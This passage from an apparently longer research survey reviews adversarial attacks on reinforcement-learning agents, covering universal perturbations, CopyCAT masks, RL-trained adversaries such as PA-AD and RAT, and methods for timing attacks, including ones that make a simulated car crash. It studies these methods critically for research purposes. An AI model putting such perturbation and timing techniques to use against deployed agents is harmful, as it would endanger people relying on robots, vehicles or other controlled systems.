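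The fixed perturbation was worse at steering the agent than at disrupting it. When the adversary tried to push one joint in a chosen direction, the perturbation changed that joint's movement by less than 1%, compared with up to 4.6% for the generator.

### A fixed perturbation against an agent with memory

The 2026 study that introduced *CIVA* also tested a universal perturbation, one of five existing attacks used for comparison. The victim was DreamerV3, an agent that combines its observations over time in an internal memory. The researchers computed the perturbation from the victim's clean observations and began the attack at step 200 of each episode, with b = 24/255 (about 0.094).

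The perturbation lowered the reward of a simulated walker by 23%, from 952 to 731, and the score in the survival game Crafter by 30%, from 10.1 to 7.1. In Pong it lowered the score only from 21 to 18. The DQN agent in Tekgul and colleagues' experiments lost every point at about a tenth of this budget. DreamerV3's memory may have protected it, but the two studies also differ in how the victims learned and how the adversary computed the perturbation.

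A fixed perturbation isn't always weaker than one that changes. The maximal action difference attack has a similar aim but computes a new perturbation for every frame. It did much more damage than the universal perturbation in Pong, where it lowered the score to 7, but it took only 2% of the walker's reward and 20% of the score in Crafter. The researchers argue that the agent's memory dilutes perturbations computed separately for each frame, but they also attribute the universal perturbation's weak result in Pong to its unchanging pattern.

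### What the choice of recordings costs

States from **the victim's own clean runs** match those it visits under attack exactly at the first attacked step, but less well as its mistakes accumulate. In *Consistent Attack*, Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues (2022) tested how this mismatch affects the attack, using agents that navigate through simulated buildings to a given point. They computed one fixed perturbation from clean rollouts, choosing it to make the victim's preferred actions as unlikely as possible on average. For two others, they repeatedly recorded rollouts under the current perturbation and updated it. One weighted each action by the reward that followed, and the other by whether the run reached its goal.

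The table shows how often an agent with a depth camera reached its goal. Without an attack, it did so in 93% of episodes.

| Rollouts used | Clean rollouts | Attacked rollouts, weighted by reward | Attacked rollouts, weighted by goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| 10 | 51% | 43% | 45% |
| 15 | 49% | 16% | 47% |

Tripling the number of clean rollouts didn't help, as one would expect if the sample lacks certain kinds of states. But attacked states can't fully explain the 16%, because the goal-weighted version used them too and barely improved. That version learns nothing from runs in which the victim fails, so it has fewer runs to learn from as the attack gets stronger. The reward-weighted version changed both the states and their weights, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

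The disadvantage of using clean runs also varied between sets of buildings. In one set, with five rollouts, the agent still reached its goal in 44% of episodes under the perturbation computed from clean runs, compared with 9% under the reward-weighted version and 5% under the goal-weighted version. In another set, the perturbation from clean runs reduced success from 80% to 4%, so a better sample could reduce it only slightly further.

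**Training demonstrations** differ from the victim's states even before the attack starts. They show where a person took the robot, whereas a cloned policy makes small errors that lead it elsewhere. The attack then moves the robot even further from the demonstrated states. In the two harder tasks that Kalra and colleagues tested, this mismatch did not visibly weaken the attack, because the attack already prevented almost every success. The mismatch may explain some of the robot's remaining successes in lifting the cube and in the surgical tasks. Testing this would require computing a second fixed perturbation from the robot's own runs and comparing the two, which neither study did. Demonstrations are practical for the adversary because they may be public, so the adversary can prepare the attack before seeing the robot.

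**Another policy's runs** can differ from the victim's in skill and route. In the earlier tests on safe controllers, demonstrations from a second controller often worked as well as the victim's own. But that attack computed a new perturbation at every step, so the result may not hold for a fixed perturbation.

Transfer tests, which compute a perturbation on one policy and apply it to another, mostly measure the effect of changing the network rather than the states. Kalra and colleagues used the same demonstrations whichever policy's network they computed the perturbation on, so any loss of strength came from the change of network. The loss was large in the cube task, where the victim succeeded 97% of the time under perturbations computed on other diffusion policies, compared with 47% under perturbations computed on its own weights. In the can task, success was 0% either way.

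Jin and colleagues found that a fixed perturbation computed on ACT transferred poorly to π₀ in suturing, and again attributed this to unseen observations. But both policies had learned from the same suturing demonstrations, so differences between the networks are at least as likely to explain the result. A perturbation computed from debridement recordings also did poorly in suturing. This suggests that recordings from the wrong source can weaken an attack, but switching to a different surgical task is an extreme case, and the policy's weights may have differed too.

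The adversary can also optimise a fixed perturbation without stored states. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, optimised the surface pattern of a small ball that disrupts a robot when the ball is in view. For each update, they ran the robot with two slightly different versions of the pattern and compared how much each disturbed the robot's path and whether the task failed. Each update therefore reflected the states that the pattern itself caused. The ball lowered the average success rates of two robot models by 31% and 40% across 13 simulated tasks, but the optimisation took about a week on a high-end graphics processor.

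A stored dataset has none of these drawbacks when the victim's actions don't affect its next observation. In *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a public dataset of recorded network traffic to attack an agent that labels traffic as harmless or malicious. A wrong label doesn't change the next record.

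### Scoring the attack on fresh episodes

A universal perturbation has thousands of adjustable entries, so it can fit accidental details of the recorded frames. Its flip rate may then be much higher on those frames than on new ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a gap of less than two percentage points for each of six classifiers when they limited the change per pixel, but they used 10,000 images, which were far more varied than the frames from a few rollouts.

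To reveal the problem, the tester has to hold back whole episodes, because frames held back at random would still have nearly identical neighbours in the sample. Held-out data is enough for an image classifier, and *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025), for example, measures its perturbations on 50,000 separate images. For an agent, held-out recordings give only a flip rate, so the tester has to run new episodes under attack to measure the harm.

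These episodes also need different starting conditions from the recorded ones, or they will begin in the same states the adversary used. Tekgul and colleagues used different random seeds for training and evaluation, and Yang and colleagues put the ball in a new random position for each test.

The number of test episodes limits what a comparison can show. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points with 10 episodes, 4 points with the 150 Kalra and colleagues used, and 1.6 points with the 994 in Ying and colleagues' largest test. In the surgical study, ACT's drop from nine successes to six in debridement could easily be due to chance.

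Running many test episodes with a single perturbation evaluates only that perturbation. A different recording, or the same states in a different order, could produce a stronger or weaker one. To evaluate the method, a tester should repeat the whole procedure several times, from recording to attack.

The tester should also test random noise of the same size as the perturbation on fresh episodes. In the cube task, noise reduced the success rate of one of Kalra and colleagues' policies, a recurrent network, from 95% to 41%. The fixed perturbation reduced it to zero, so noise, which requires no recorded states, caused a drop more than half as large.

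## How an attack changes the states the agent visits

An attack that changes the victim's actions also changes which states the victim visits, so the adversary can't tell from clean rollouts alone whether a perturbation will keep working.

### Three visitation distributions

Suppose an adversary wants a Pong agent to keep its paddle at the top of the screen. In clean rollouts, the paddle follows the ball. The adversary can record rollouts of the behaviour it wants by running a second policy that always moves up, and in these the paddle stays at the top. In attacked rollouts, the paddle is mostly near the top, but it starts moving back towards the ball whenever the perturbation fails. These three kinds of rollout have different visitation distributions.

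The attacked distribution equals the clean one if the attack never changes an action, and the intended one if the attack always produces the intended action. If the attack succeeds only some of the time, the attacked distribution can include states that are missing from both. For example, a car may normally stay on the motorway, while the adversary wants it to take an exit. An attack that works half the time could steer the car into the barrier between the motorway and the exit.

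The attacked distribution is sure to be close to the intended one only if the attack's success rate is very high. An attacked rollout matches the intended behaviour until the first failure, so the formula for random deviations in mixed rollouts applies, with the failure rate in place of q. At γ = 0.99, up to 94% of the attacked sample comes after at least one failure if the attack produces the intended action 85% of the time. This upper limit falls to 50% at a success rate of 99% and to 9% at 99.9%. The actual difference between the two distributions is smaller if the victim soon returns to the intended course.

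An adversary who only wants to lower the victim's return has no particular behaviour to record, so the only distributions that matter are those of the states the victim visits with and without the attack. By the performance difference lemma, the distribution under attack determines how much return the victim loses.

### Why clean recordings can mislead

A perturbation can look good on clean recordings and do worse in use. In a simple example, a flipped action takes the victim off its usual path or keeps it off, and an unflipped action returns it to the path or keeps it there. The adversary can choose an uneven perturbation, which flips 90% of actions on the path and 30% off it, or an even one, which flips 70% in both places.

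Clean recordings contain only states on the path, so the uneven perturbation appears to be better, at 90% against 70%. To find its long-run flip rate, let x be the share of time that the victim spends off the path. The victim is off the path exactly when the attack flipped its last action, so

x = 0.9(1 − x) + 0.3x,

which gives x = 0.9/1.6, or about 56%. This is also the flip rate, because every flip leads to one step off the path.

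| Perturbation | Clean recordings | First two attacked steps, on average | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 90% | 63% | 56% |
| Even | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The uneven perturbation is better only if the attack lasts a single step. It flips 90% of actions at the first step but only 36% at the second, because the victim has usually left the path by then.

Improving this perturbation on the path would hardly help, since flipping every action there would raise its long-run rate only to 59%. Raising its rate off the path from 30% to 40% would help slightly more, bringing the long-run rate to 60%. To match the even perturbation, it would have to flip about 61% of actions off the path.

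Clean recordings can also make an attack look too weak. A perturbation that flips 50% of actions on the path and 90% off it would show a flip rate of 50% on clean recordings, but its long-run rate is 83% because the victim rarely returns to the path after leaving it. A tester can detect errors in either direction by running a few attacked episodes and comparing their flip rate with the rate on clean recordings.

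### CopyCAT: masks that worked in unfamiliar states

Clean recordings were enough for one attack that was meant to change the victim's behaviour completely. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2020), in *CopyCAT*, made one trained agent follow the policy of another. Their adversary watches the victim play and stores 10,000 observations from these runs. It then computes one fixed perturbation, or mask, for each action the victim can take. The mask δₐ for action a maximises the average over the stored observations of

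log π(a | newest frame + δₐ, three earlier frames),

while no entry of the mask exceeds the budget b. A penalty also keeps the mask's total size small. During the attack, the target policy chooses an action for the current state of the game, and the adversary adds the mask for that action to the newest frame.

Hussenot and colleagues attacked DQN agents, using a target policy from Rainbow, a stronger successor to DQN. They chose Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid, three Atari games in which Rainbow scored clearly higher than DQN. This let them test behaviour as well as single actions, because a successful attack would make the victim play like Rainbow and so raise its score towards Rainbow's. They tested five victims per game, with 80 runs each, and used sticky actions.

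The masks still worked on the attacked victim, even though the researchers expected it to meet observations unlike those in the recordings. At budgets of 0.04 and above (about ten brightness levels in an 8-bit image), with a light penalty on size, the victims consistently scored as much as Rainbow. At its strongest, the attack produced the intended action more than 99% of the time.

Attacks with lower success rates did not reproduce Rainbow's behaviour. With one setting in Space Invaders, the victim took the intended action 85% of the time, but its score never reached Rainbow's. A targeted fast gradient sign attack, computed afresh for each frame, peaked at about 75% in the same game and didn't match Rainbow's score in any of the three games. The difference between 85% and 99% compounds over successive actions. If failures are independent, the probability of ten intended actions in a row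 is 20% at an 85% success rate and 90% at 99%. Each failure can also put the victim in a position that Rainbow would have avoided.

Hussenot and colleagues suggest that each mask shifts the whole range of possible observations into a region where the victim prefers one particular action. The content of the frame would then matter little, and the mask would work in whichever states the victim visited. They present this as a hypothesis and did not test it. One test would be to add the masks to frames the game never produces, such as those from a different game, and check whether the victim still takes the intended action.

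A simpler explanation is that the new observations may have resembled the old ones, because DQN and Rainbow had both learned to score highly in the same game. The researchers also attacked DQN agents with random weights, which play very differently from Rainbow, and the masks worked on them too. But the fast gradient sign attack did at least as well on these agents, so they may just have been easy to fool. In another test, a mask computed from 80 photographs made an image classifier label 88% of new photographs "tiger shark", compared with 90% of the original ones. This shows that a mask can work on images it was not computed from, but all the photographs came from the same collection.

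The adversary computes each mask with three clean earlier frames, but during the attack those frames have masks on them too. This mismatch would exist even if the attack did not change where the victim goes. A variant for victims with unknown weights addresses it by computing 100 candidate masks for each action, testing each one with randomly chosen masks on the three earlier frames, and keeping the best. The frames still come from stored recordings, so this prepares the masks for earlier masks but not for new positions in the game. In preliminary tests on Air Raid, this variant worked, though less well than the attack with full access.

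### Recording new states under the current attack

An adversary who can run the attack in advance can compute a perturbation, record the states the victim visits under it, use those states to compute a better perturbation, and repeat. This way, the adversary doesn't have to rely on clean recordings alone.

This resembles DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), a method that *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* introduced for programs that imitate an expert. As with the cloned robot policies, small errors take such a program into states that the expert never demonstrated, where it's more likely to make another. DAgger corrects this in rounds:

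1. The program acts and records the states it reaches.
2. The expert gives the right action for each of these states.
3. The program adds the new examples to all the earlier ones and trains again.

With such rounds, the worst-case loss from the program's errors grows in proportion to the length of the run rather than to its square, provided that the expert could recover from a mistake with little further loss.

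In an attack, the victim's policy stays fixed while the perturbation improves from round to round. The adversary doesn't need a human expert. In a targeted attack like CopyCAT, the target policy can supply the intended action for any state. In an untargeted attack, the adversary can compute the action the victim would have taken without interference and push the victim away from it. The main difficulty is running the attack repeatedly, which requires a copy of the environment or a real victim whose owner doesn't notice.

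The two perturbations from the earlier example show how the rounds work. Suppose that in each round the adversary records the same number of states, adds them to the pool from earlier rounds, and chooses the perturbation with the higher flip rate on the whole pool. For simplicity, the table uses long-run frequencies for the attacked rounds.

| Round | Attack during recording | New states on the path | Pooled states on the path | Flip rate on the pool, uneven / even | Choice |
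|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 100% | 100% | 90% / 70% | Uneven |
| 2 | Uneven | 44% | 72% | 73% / 70% | Uneven |
| 3 | Uneven | 44% | 63% | 68% / 70% | Even |
| 4 | Even | 30% | 54% | 63% / 70% | Even |

The clean states from the first round delay the switch to the even perturbation, which is the right choice. An adversary who used only the newest states would switch in round 2. But keeping old states also stops a new perturbation from losing the strengths of earlier ones.

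DAgger's guarantee is useful only if some policy can do well on all the pooled states at once, so it doesn't automatically carry over to attacks. There may be no universal perturbation within a small budget that works well on such a varied pool, however many rounds the adversary records. This may partly explain why, when Ying and colleagues repeatedly updated their navigation attack on attacked rollouts, one version became much stronger and another barely changed.

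### Adversaries trained by reinforcement learning

Another way to get attacked states is to make the adversary a reinforcement-learning agent. It observes the true state, chooses a perturbation as its action, and receives the negative of the victim's reward. The fixed victim is then part of the adversary's environment. The adversary learns from rollouts perturbed by a recent version of its own attack, so its training states change as the attack improves.

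Such an adversary can also plan ahead. In the corridor with side rooms, a step left puts the victim two cells behind and a brief visit to a side room only one, so an attack that chooses the worst single action would always pick the step left. Trapping the victim in a room can delay it far more, but the adversary can discover this only by attacking the victim inside a room. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call attacks that consider only the current step myopic, and give the example of a victim that a better adversary could lead into a trap.

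SA-RL, published in 2021 by the same group as the maximal action difference attack, uses reinforcement learning directly to train an adversary that outputs a change to every number in the observation. In principle it can find the strongest possible attack, and it doesn't need the victim's weights. When the observations are images, though, the adversary has to choose thousands of pixel changes at every step and learn from the victim's reward which of them helped.

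Sun and colleagues designed PA-AD to make this search easier by splitting the adversary in two. A part called the director learns by reinforcement learning how the victim's action probabilities should change. Another part, the actor, uses the victim's weights to find a perturbation that pushes the probabilities as far as possible in that direction. One step of training works as follows:

1. The director sees the true state and picks a direction. For a victim that always takes its preferred action, this just means naming an action.
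2. The actor computes the perturbation within the budget.
3. The victim acts on the altered observation and the game moves on.
4. The director stores the state, its choice, the victim's reward with the sign reversed, and the next state. It then updates its policy.

In an Atari game, the director chooses among at most 18 actions instead of setting thousands of pixels. Sun and colleagues proved that, even with this simplification, the best director and actor together form a strongest possible adversary.

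The table gives the victim's average score under SA-RL, PA-AD and the most damaging of the other attacks that Sun and colleagues tested. The victims are DQN agents on Atari and PPO agents on the simulated robots, all without a defence.

| Task | No attack | Best other attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| Road Runner | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
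| Hopper | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

SA-RL beat the simpler attacks on all four robots, whose observations contain between 11 and 111 numbers, but had almost no effect in the three Atari games. In those games, SA-RL and PA-AD trained for the same number of steps, both on attacked rollouts. Training under attack is therefore not enough if the adversary can't find a perturbation that works. It may not provide new states either, because a victim whose actions hardly change keeps visiting the same states as without an attack. PA-AD's actor can change the victim's actions from the start, so its director soon gets training data from the states that follow a mistake.

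These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of training on attacked states, because the learned adversaries also plan ahead, unlike the simpler attacks. An experiment could isolate it by training PA-AD's director separately on two fixed sets of recordings, one with clean states and one with attacked states.

### RAT: letting the intended policy finish the run

Training under the current attack works poorly when the behaviour the adversary wants is far from what the attack can yet produce. Suppose a robot arm has learned to open a drawer, and the adversary wants it to close the drawer instead. At first, the perturbations only make the arm fumble near the handle. The recordings then contain no states in which the arm is pushing the drawer shut, so the adversary can't learn what to do in those states.

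*RAT* fills this gap with its intention policy, the second policy that the victim is supposed to imitate. For each recorded run, the method picks a switching step at random from the whole run. The attacked victim acts until that step, and the intention policy finishes the run. The runs therefore range from almost entirely attacked behaviour to almost entirely intended behaviour. Those in between include states in which the intention policy continues from where the attacked victim stopped.

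Each policy controls half of the steps on average, but the split changes over the run. The attacked victim takes nearly all the early steps and only about 5% of the steps in the last tenth of the run. The sample therefore contains few late mistakes by the victim, although it includes the late stages of the intended behaviour.

The adversary trains on the stored states to bring the perturbed victim's action probabilities closer to those of the intention policy, which has the same role as the expert in DAgger. The intention policy is itself still learning, from comparisons between pairs of short recordings. In the experiments, a program made these comparisons in place of people.

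RAT also learns how much weight to give each stored state, in two alternating steps:

1. The adversary takes a training step in which each state counts according to its current weight.
2. The method measures how well the perturbed victim now does by the intention policy's own standard of success. It raises the weight of states where a closer match to the intention policy also improves this measure, and lowers the weight of states where a closer match makes it worse.

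An ablation study measured how often the attack succeeded when each component was removed in turn. In the drawer tasks, the victim had to move the object to a place far from its original goal. In the faucet tasks, it had to do the opposite of what it had learned.

| Task | Full method | Without weights | Without mixed runs | Without the intention policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 99.1% | 91.3% | 68.0% | 21.7% |
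| Drawer Close | 80.9% | 70.2% | 26.0% | 8.0% |
| Faucet Open | 84.4% | 89.8% | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| Faucet Close | 95.1% | 94.1% | 59.1% | 13.0% |

Removing the mixed runs lowered the attack's success rate by between 27 and 55 percentage points. Removing the weights lowered it by at most 11, and in Faucet Open the attack did better without them. The averages cover only five runs and success rates varied widely in the main experiments, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The way the runs are recorded should matter more than the weights, because weights can correct the proportions of a sample but can't add states missing from it. The experiment removes the mixture as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the attacked states, the intended states or the transitions between them help most.

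RAT also did much better than SA-RL and PA-AD in most of the 16 tests. The researchers attribute the other two methods' low success rates to distribution drift, meaning that those adversaries trained on states that differed from the states of the intended behaviour. But drift can't be the whole explanation, because in two tasks SA-RL's problem was mainly the quality of its reward. All three methods normally learned from estimated rewards. When the researchers gave SA-RL the true rewards for the intended task, its success rate rose from 26% to 100% in Drawer Open with a distant goal, compared with 97.5% for RAT, and from 23.5% to 99% in Window Close, compared with 72.5% for RAT.

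Drift is a more convincing explanation when the attack had to make the victim do the opposite of its own task. There, SA-RL succeeded in at most 15% of attempts in six of the eight tasks even with the true rewards, while RAT succeeded in at least 77%. Rewards for reaching a goal provide little guidance if the attack never gets the victim close to it.

### Learning from earlier attacks

An adversary can also start from recordings of other attacks. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* does this with a sequence model, a type of network used for language, which produces each perturbation from the recent history of states, actions and perturbations.

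The recorded attacks have to be reasonably effective. In one experiment, the researchers trained the model on 20,000 runs from one of three sources: fast gradient sign attacks that cut the victim's reward by more than 80%, attacks that cut it by 50% to 80%, and random noise on the observations, which cut it by at most 50%. The table shows the DQN victim's score under the resulting attacks.

| Game | No attack | Trained on strong attacks | Trained on medium attacks | Trained on random noise |
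|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 2,385 | 360 | 367 | 2,326 |
| Qbert | 17,891 | 237 | 379 | 5,021 |

The attack that learned from noisy runs did almost nothing in Seaquest, but in Qbert it removed 72% of the reward, more than was lost in any of the runs it had learned from. The noisy runs are probably closer to normal play, but they also contain worse perturbations for the model to copy, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

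A little noise in the training data may still be useful. In Chopper Command and Space Invaders, a model trained on recordings with random noise in 20% of the data learned more slowly and less steadily than one trained on an equally large set without noise, but it ended up producing stronger attacks.

The evidence on variety is mixed. On the Pendulum and Walker control tasks, an equal mix of runs from four attack methods gave stronger results than the same number of runs from any one method. In Pong, recordings of the fast gradient sign method led to an average score of −13.8 across the four victims, compared with −10.8 to −11.5 for the other three sources, although the researchers saw no obvious effect for most sources.

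All of these attacks were much weaker than the main version, which was trained on the full mixture of 40,000 runs and lowered the Pong score to about −20 or −21. The main version had twice as much data and more variety, so it's unclear which made it stronger. In separate tests on simulated robots, more data generally helped up to about 30,000 runs.

*Sharpening the Spear* (Fan, Lei and Chang, 2025) combines earlier attacks with new rollouts. The adversary tries to make a simulated self-driving car crash, and in the main experiment it may alter at most four observations in a run of up to 30 steps. With so few interventions, an untrained adversary seldom causes a crash, which leaves it little to learn from.

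Fan and colleagues first trained an expert to imitate 250,000 recorded steps from successful attacks in several driving scenarios. They then trained a new adversary by reinforcement learning on its own attacked rollouts, with a penalty for differing from the expert. Much as in DAgger, the states came from the current attack, and the expert supplied only suggested actions. Because the expert had itself learned by imitation, it could be wrong in unfamiliar states, so they combined five versions of it to make the suggestions less definite where the versions disagree. They also reduced the penalty as the adversary's results improved, because permanently penalizing differences from an imperfect expert would keep the adversary from reaching the best attack.

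The table shows how often the car crashed, averaged over five trained adversaries. PPO, SAC and TD3 are the algorithms that trained the victims.

| Scenario | Victim | Without expert | With expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | PPO | 54.7% | 63.7% |
| Left turn | SAC | 72.3% | 81.2% |
| Left turn | TD3 | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| Merging | PPO | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Merging | SAC | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| Merging | TD3 | 65.5% | 56.0% |

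The expert strengthened the attack on all three victims in the left turn. In merging, it improved no attack by more than half a percentage point and weakened the one on the TD3 victim. The quality of the expert probably explains the difference. When the expert alone attacked the PPO victim, it caused crashes in 51% of left turns but in only 16% of merges, far fewer than an adversary trained from scratch to attack merging cars.

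## Choosing the moments at which to attack

An adversary with a perturbation ready still has to decide when to use it. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents with learned world models, points out that altering every observation may require too much computing power or access. Such frequent alterations also make the attack easier to detect. An adversary limited to a few alterations has to choose states a second time, picking the few worth attacking from those the victim passes through.

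There are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to place 20 alterations in a rollout of 1,000 steps, too many to try, and any alteration that changes an action also changes the states that follow. Most methods therefore score the current state and attack when the score exceeds a threshold.

### Three measures of a critical state

A critical state is one in which the choice of action strongly affects the victim's later reward. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) measures this effect as the variance of the expected return across actions, treating every action as equally likely. It counts the 10% of states with the highest variance as critical. In the two-action version of Pong, the variance is 0.000025 when the ball is far away (action values of 0.50 and 0.49) and 0.25 when the ball is about to pass the paddle (0.50 and −0.50).

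This calculation needs accurate action values, which an adversary may not have. Attacks have used three other measures:

- The preference gap is the difference between the probabilities that the victim gives to its most and least preferred actions.
- The estimated value is the return that the victim's own network expects from the state.
- The measured loss is the drop in return when someone changes the action and lets the game continue.

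These can disagree completely. The table shows three made-up moments in two-action Pong for a victim that always takes its preferred action. The value is the expected outcome of the current point, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

| Moment | Preference gap | Value | Loss from the other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ball is moving away and the victim moves up out of habit | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
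| The ball has passed the opponent's paddle | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0 |
| The ball is about to reach the victim's paddle | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

An adversary that can make only one alteration would attack the first moment if it chose by preference gap, the second if it chose by value, and the third if it chose by measured loss. Only the attack on the third moment makes the victim lose the point.

In the first moment, the victim chooses confidently, but little is at stake. This can happen because many training methods keep raising the probability of an action as long as it is even slightly better than the others, so a probability of 99% doesn't mean that the other actions are much worse. In the second moment, the victim has already won the point and can't lose it. A high value shows that the victim is doing well, but not that it has a lot to lose.

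Researchers disagree about whether confidence is a sign of a critical state. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) looks for states where the action probabilities have low entropy, meaning that the victim strongly prefers a few actions. *CARL* (2025), a training method that concentrates on critical states, looks for high entropy, on the grounds that choosing between several plausible actions is difficult. Entropy can't resolve this disagreement because it doesn't measure how much the choice of action matters. The 2018 study found action values more reliable in practice, partly because a policy can learn to keep its entropy high by exploiting quirks of the environment.

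### How well the preference gap predicts the loss

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, compared a version of the preference gap with the measured loss. They defined the "true criticality" of step t as

c(t, n) = (expected return if the victim acts normally) − (expected return if its next n actions are random).

To estimate it, they ran the victim up to step t and recorded what happened next. They then went back to step t many times, inserted n random actions each time and let the victim continue. Each trial must run long enough to show the consequences. By their formula, capturing at least 99% of the effect takes 459 steps at γ = 0.99. This procedure is too slow to run during an attack, so measures that need less computation are attractive.

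They tested two agents on Pong and two on Beamrider, an Atari shooting game. For agents that output probabilities, they used the gap between the logarithms of the largest and smallest action probabilities. For the others, they used the gap between the largest and smallest action values. They describe the relationship between these gaps and the true criticality as noisy and weak. In Beamrider, up to four random actions caused almost no measured loss in many of the states with the highest gaps. For one Pong agent, states with middling gaps seemed to be more important than the network's outputs implied.

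The gap was still useful for sorting states into broad groups. Grushin and colleagues converted it into a safety margin, the number of random actions that the victim can probably survive without losing more than a set amount of reward. For one Beamrider agent, 47% of its losses occurred in the 5% of states with the smallest margins. An adversary who attacked only in those states would be wrong about many of them but would do far better than one who chose states at random.

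Such measures are usually tested by attacking the selected states and seeing how far the return falls. Grushin and colleagues also point out that this test reveals selected states that don't matter, but tends to miss important states that received a low score.

Even a perfectly measured loss can mislead an adversary if it is measured over random actions. Suppose that in one state, one of the six actions loses 1 point and the rest lose nothing, while in another, each of the five wrong actions loses 0.2 points. A random action loses 0.17 points on average in both states, but an adversary who can force a particular action would make the agent lose 1 point in the first and only 0.2 in the second.

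### Early attacks that picked their moments

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced the strategically timed attack, which uses the preference gap:

c(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s), taken over the actions a.

The adversary attacks whenever c(s) reaches a threshold, so a lower threshold means more attacks. For DQN agents, Lin and colleagues applied a softmax to the action values at a temperature of 1. With the two pairs of Pong values above, this gives gaps of 0.005 when the ball is far away and 0.46 when it is close, so a threshold of 0.4 would select only the second state. At a temperature of 0.01, the gaps would be 0.46 and 1.00, and the same threshold would select both states.

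At each chosen moment, the adversary computes a new perturbation to make the victim take its least preferred action. In one Pong example, an attack at step 25, when the ball was far from the paddle, did not affect the reward. An attack at step 84 changed the victim's action from up to down, and the victim missed the ball.

Lin and colleagues attacked DQN and A3C agents on five Atari games. On average, attacking 25% of the steps did as much damage as attacking all of them, so most of the alterations in the every-step attack were unnecessary. They did not test an attack on a random 25% of steps, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from choosing steps by the preference gap.

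A threshold on the gap also selects states where the attack is more likely to fail, because a small perturbation is less likely to change a strong preference than a weak one, other things being equal. This matters less when the perturbation budget is large. When it is small, the adversary should multiply the expected loss by the probability that the attack succeeds.

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, used the victim's estimated value instead. They reasoned that an attack should disrupt the victim when it is close to a reward. Their victim was an A3C agent playing Pong, and they computed perturbations with the fast gradient sign method at b = 0.001. They tested three ways to save effort:

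| Method | Altered frames per game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack every tenth frame | About 125 | Not very effective |
| Attack only when the estimated value exceeds 1.4 | About 120 | Very effective |
| Compute a perturbation every tenth frame and reuse it in between | All | As effective as a new one for every frame |

The first two methods alter nearly the same number of frames, so comparing them is a fairer test of timing than a comparison with attacking every frame. But the methods may also differ in how they space their attacks. Estimated values usually change gradually, so the frames above the threshold probably come in runs, whereas attacking every tenth frame leaves the victim nine frames in which to correct its mistake. To separate the effects of timing and spacing, an experiment would have to attack in runs of the same length at random moments.

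The value threshold probably works in Pong because a strong player's value rises as it sets up a winning shot. In a game where an attack would hurt the victim most when its value is low, the same rule would trigger attacks at the wrong times.

Reusing a perturbation reduces the computation an attack needs, but not the number of frames it alters. A perturbation computed on one frame still works on the next nine because those frames are nearly identical to the first. The reused perturbation is a short-lived version of a universal perturbation.

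Attacks at fixed intervals remain a standard test. *ARB4WM* uses them to test how often an adversary has to interfere and whether an agent's memory carries the effect of one altered frame into later ones. *ANNIE* (2025), which attacks robots that follow instructions, uses both fixed intervals and an adaptive schedule that attacks often at the beginning of a movement, to set the robot moving in the wrong direction, and skips most frames near the end. This is almost the opposite of waiting until the victim is close to a reward. An early attack can have more effect if the robot doesn't correct the error, whereas a Pong paddle has time to return to the ball.

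### Planning several steps ahead

The preference gap considers only one action, but harm can come from several actions that are harmless individually. Lin and colleagues' second method, the enchanting attack, lures the victim to a chosen target state H steps later. It works as follows:

1. The adversary trains a model that predicts future frames from the current frame and a sequence of actions. The training requires no information about the victim.
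2. It samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final frames are closest to the target, and samples new sequences similar to those. It does this for five rounds.
3. It perturbs the observation so that the victim takes the first action of the best sequence.
4. After that step, it plans again from the new state, in case the victim did something else.

To test the attack, Lin and colleagues needed target states that the victim could reach. They let the victim play for t steps, saved the game, then took H random actions and used the resulting state as the target. They then restored the saved game and tried to lure the victim to that state. The starting points ranged from the beginning of a game to 90% of the average game length, and H ranged from 1 to 120.

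This procedure is like the bursts described earlier, except that the adversary uses the resulting states as goals instead of training data. When the target was fewer than 40 steps away, the attack reached it more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the model's predictions were less accurate.

Random targets avoid the bias of choosing targets by hand, but luring an agent to one shows little about how much harm an attack could do. They may also be close by, since 40 random actions in the corridor without doors take an agent only about 5 cells from the wall. Luring a victim to a disaster that requires 40 deliberate actions could be much harder.

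In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used a prediction model to choose both the moment of attack and the altered actions. At every step, their critical point attack considers all possible sequences of N altered actions and predicts the state each would leave the victim in a few steps later. It scores the danger of these states with a function written for the task, and compares each score with the one predicted for no attack. For a simulated racing car, the score is the distance from the middle of the road. If no sequence raises the danger enough, the adversary waits. In one example, it did nothing at step 36 but attacked at step 64, because the model predicted serious damage by step 67.

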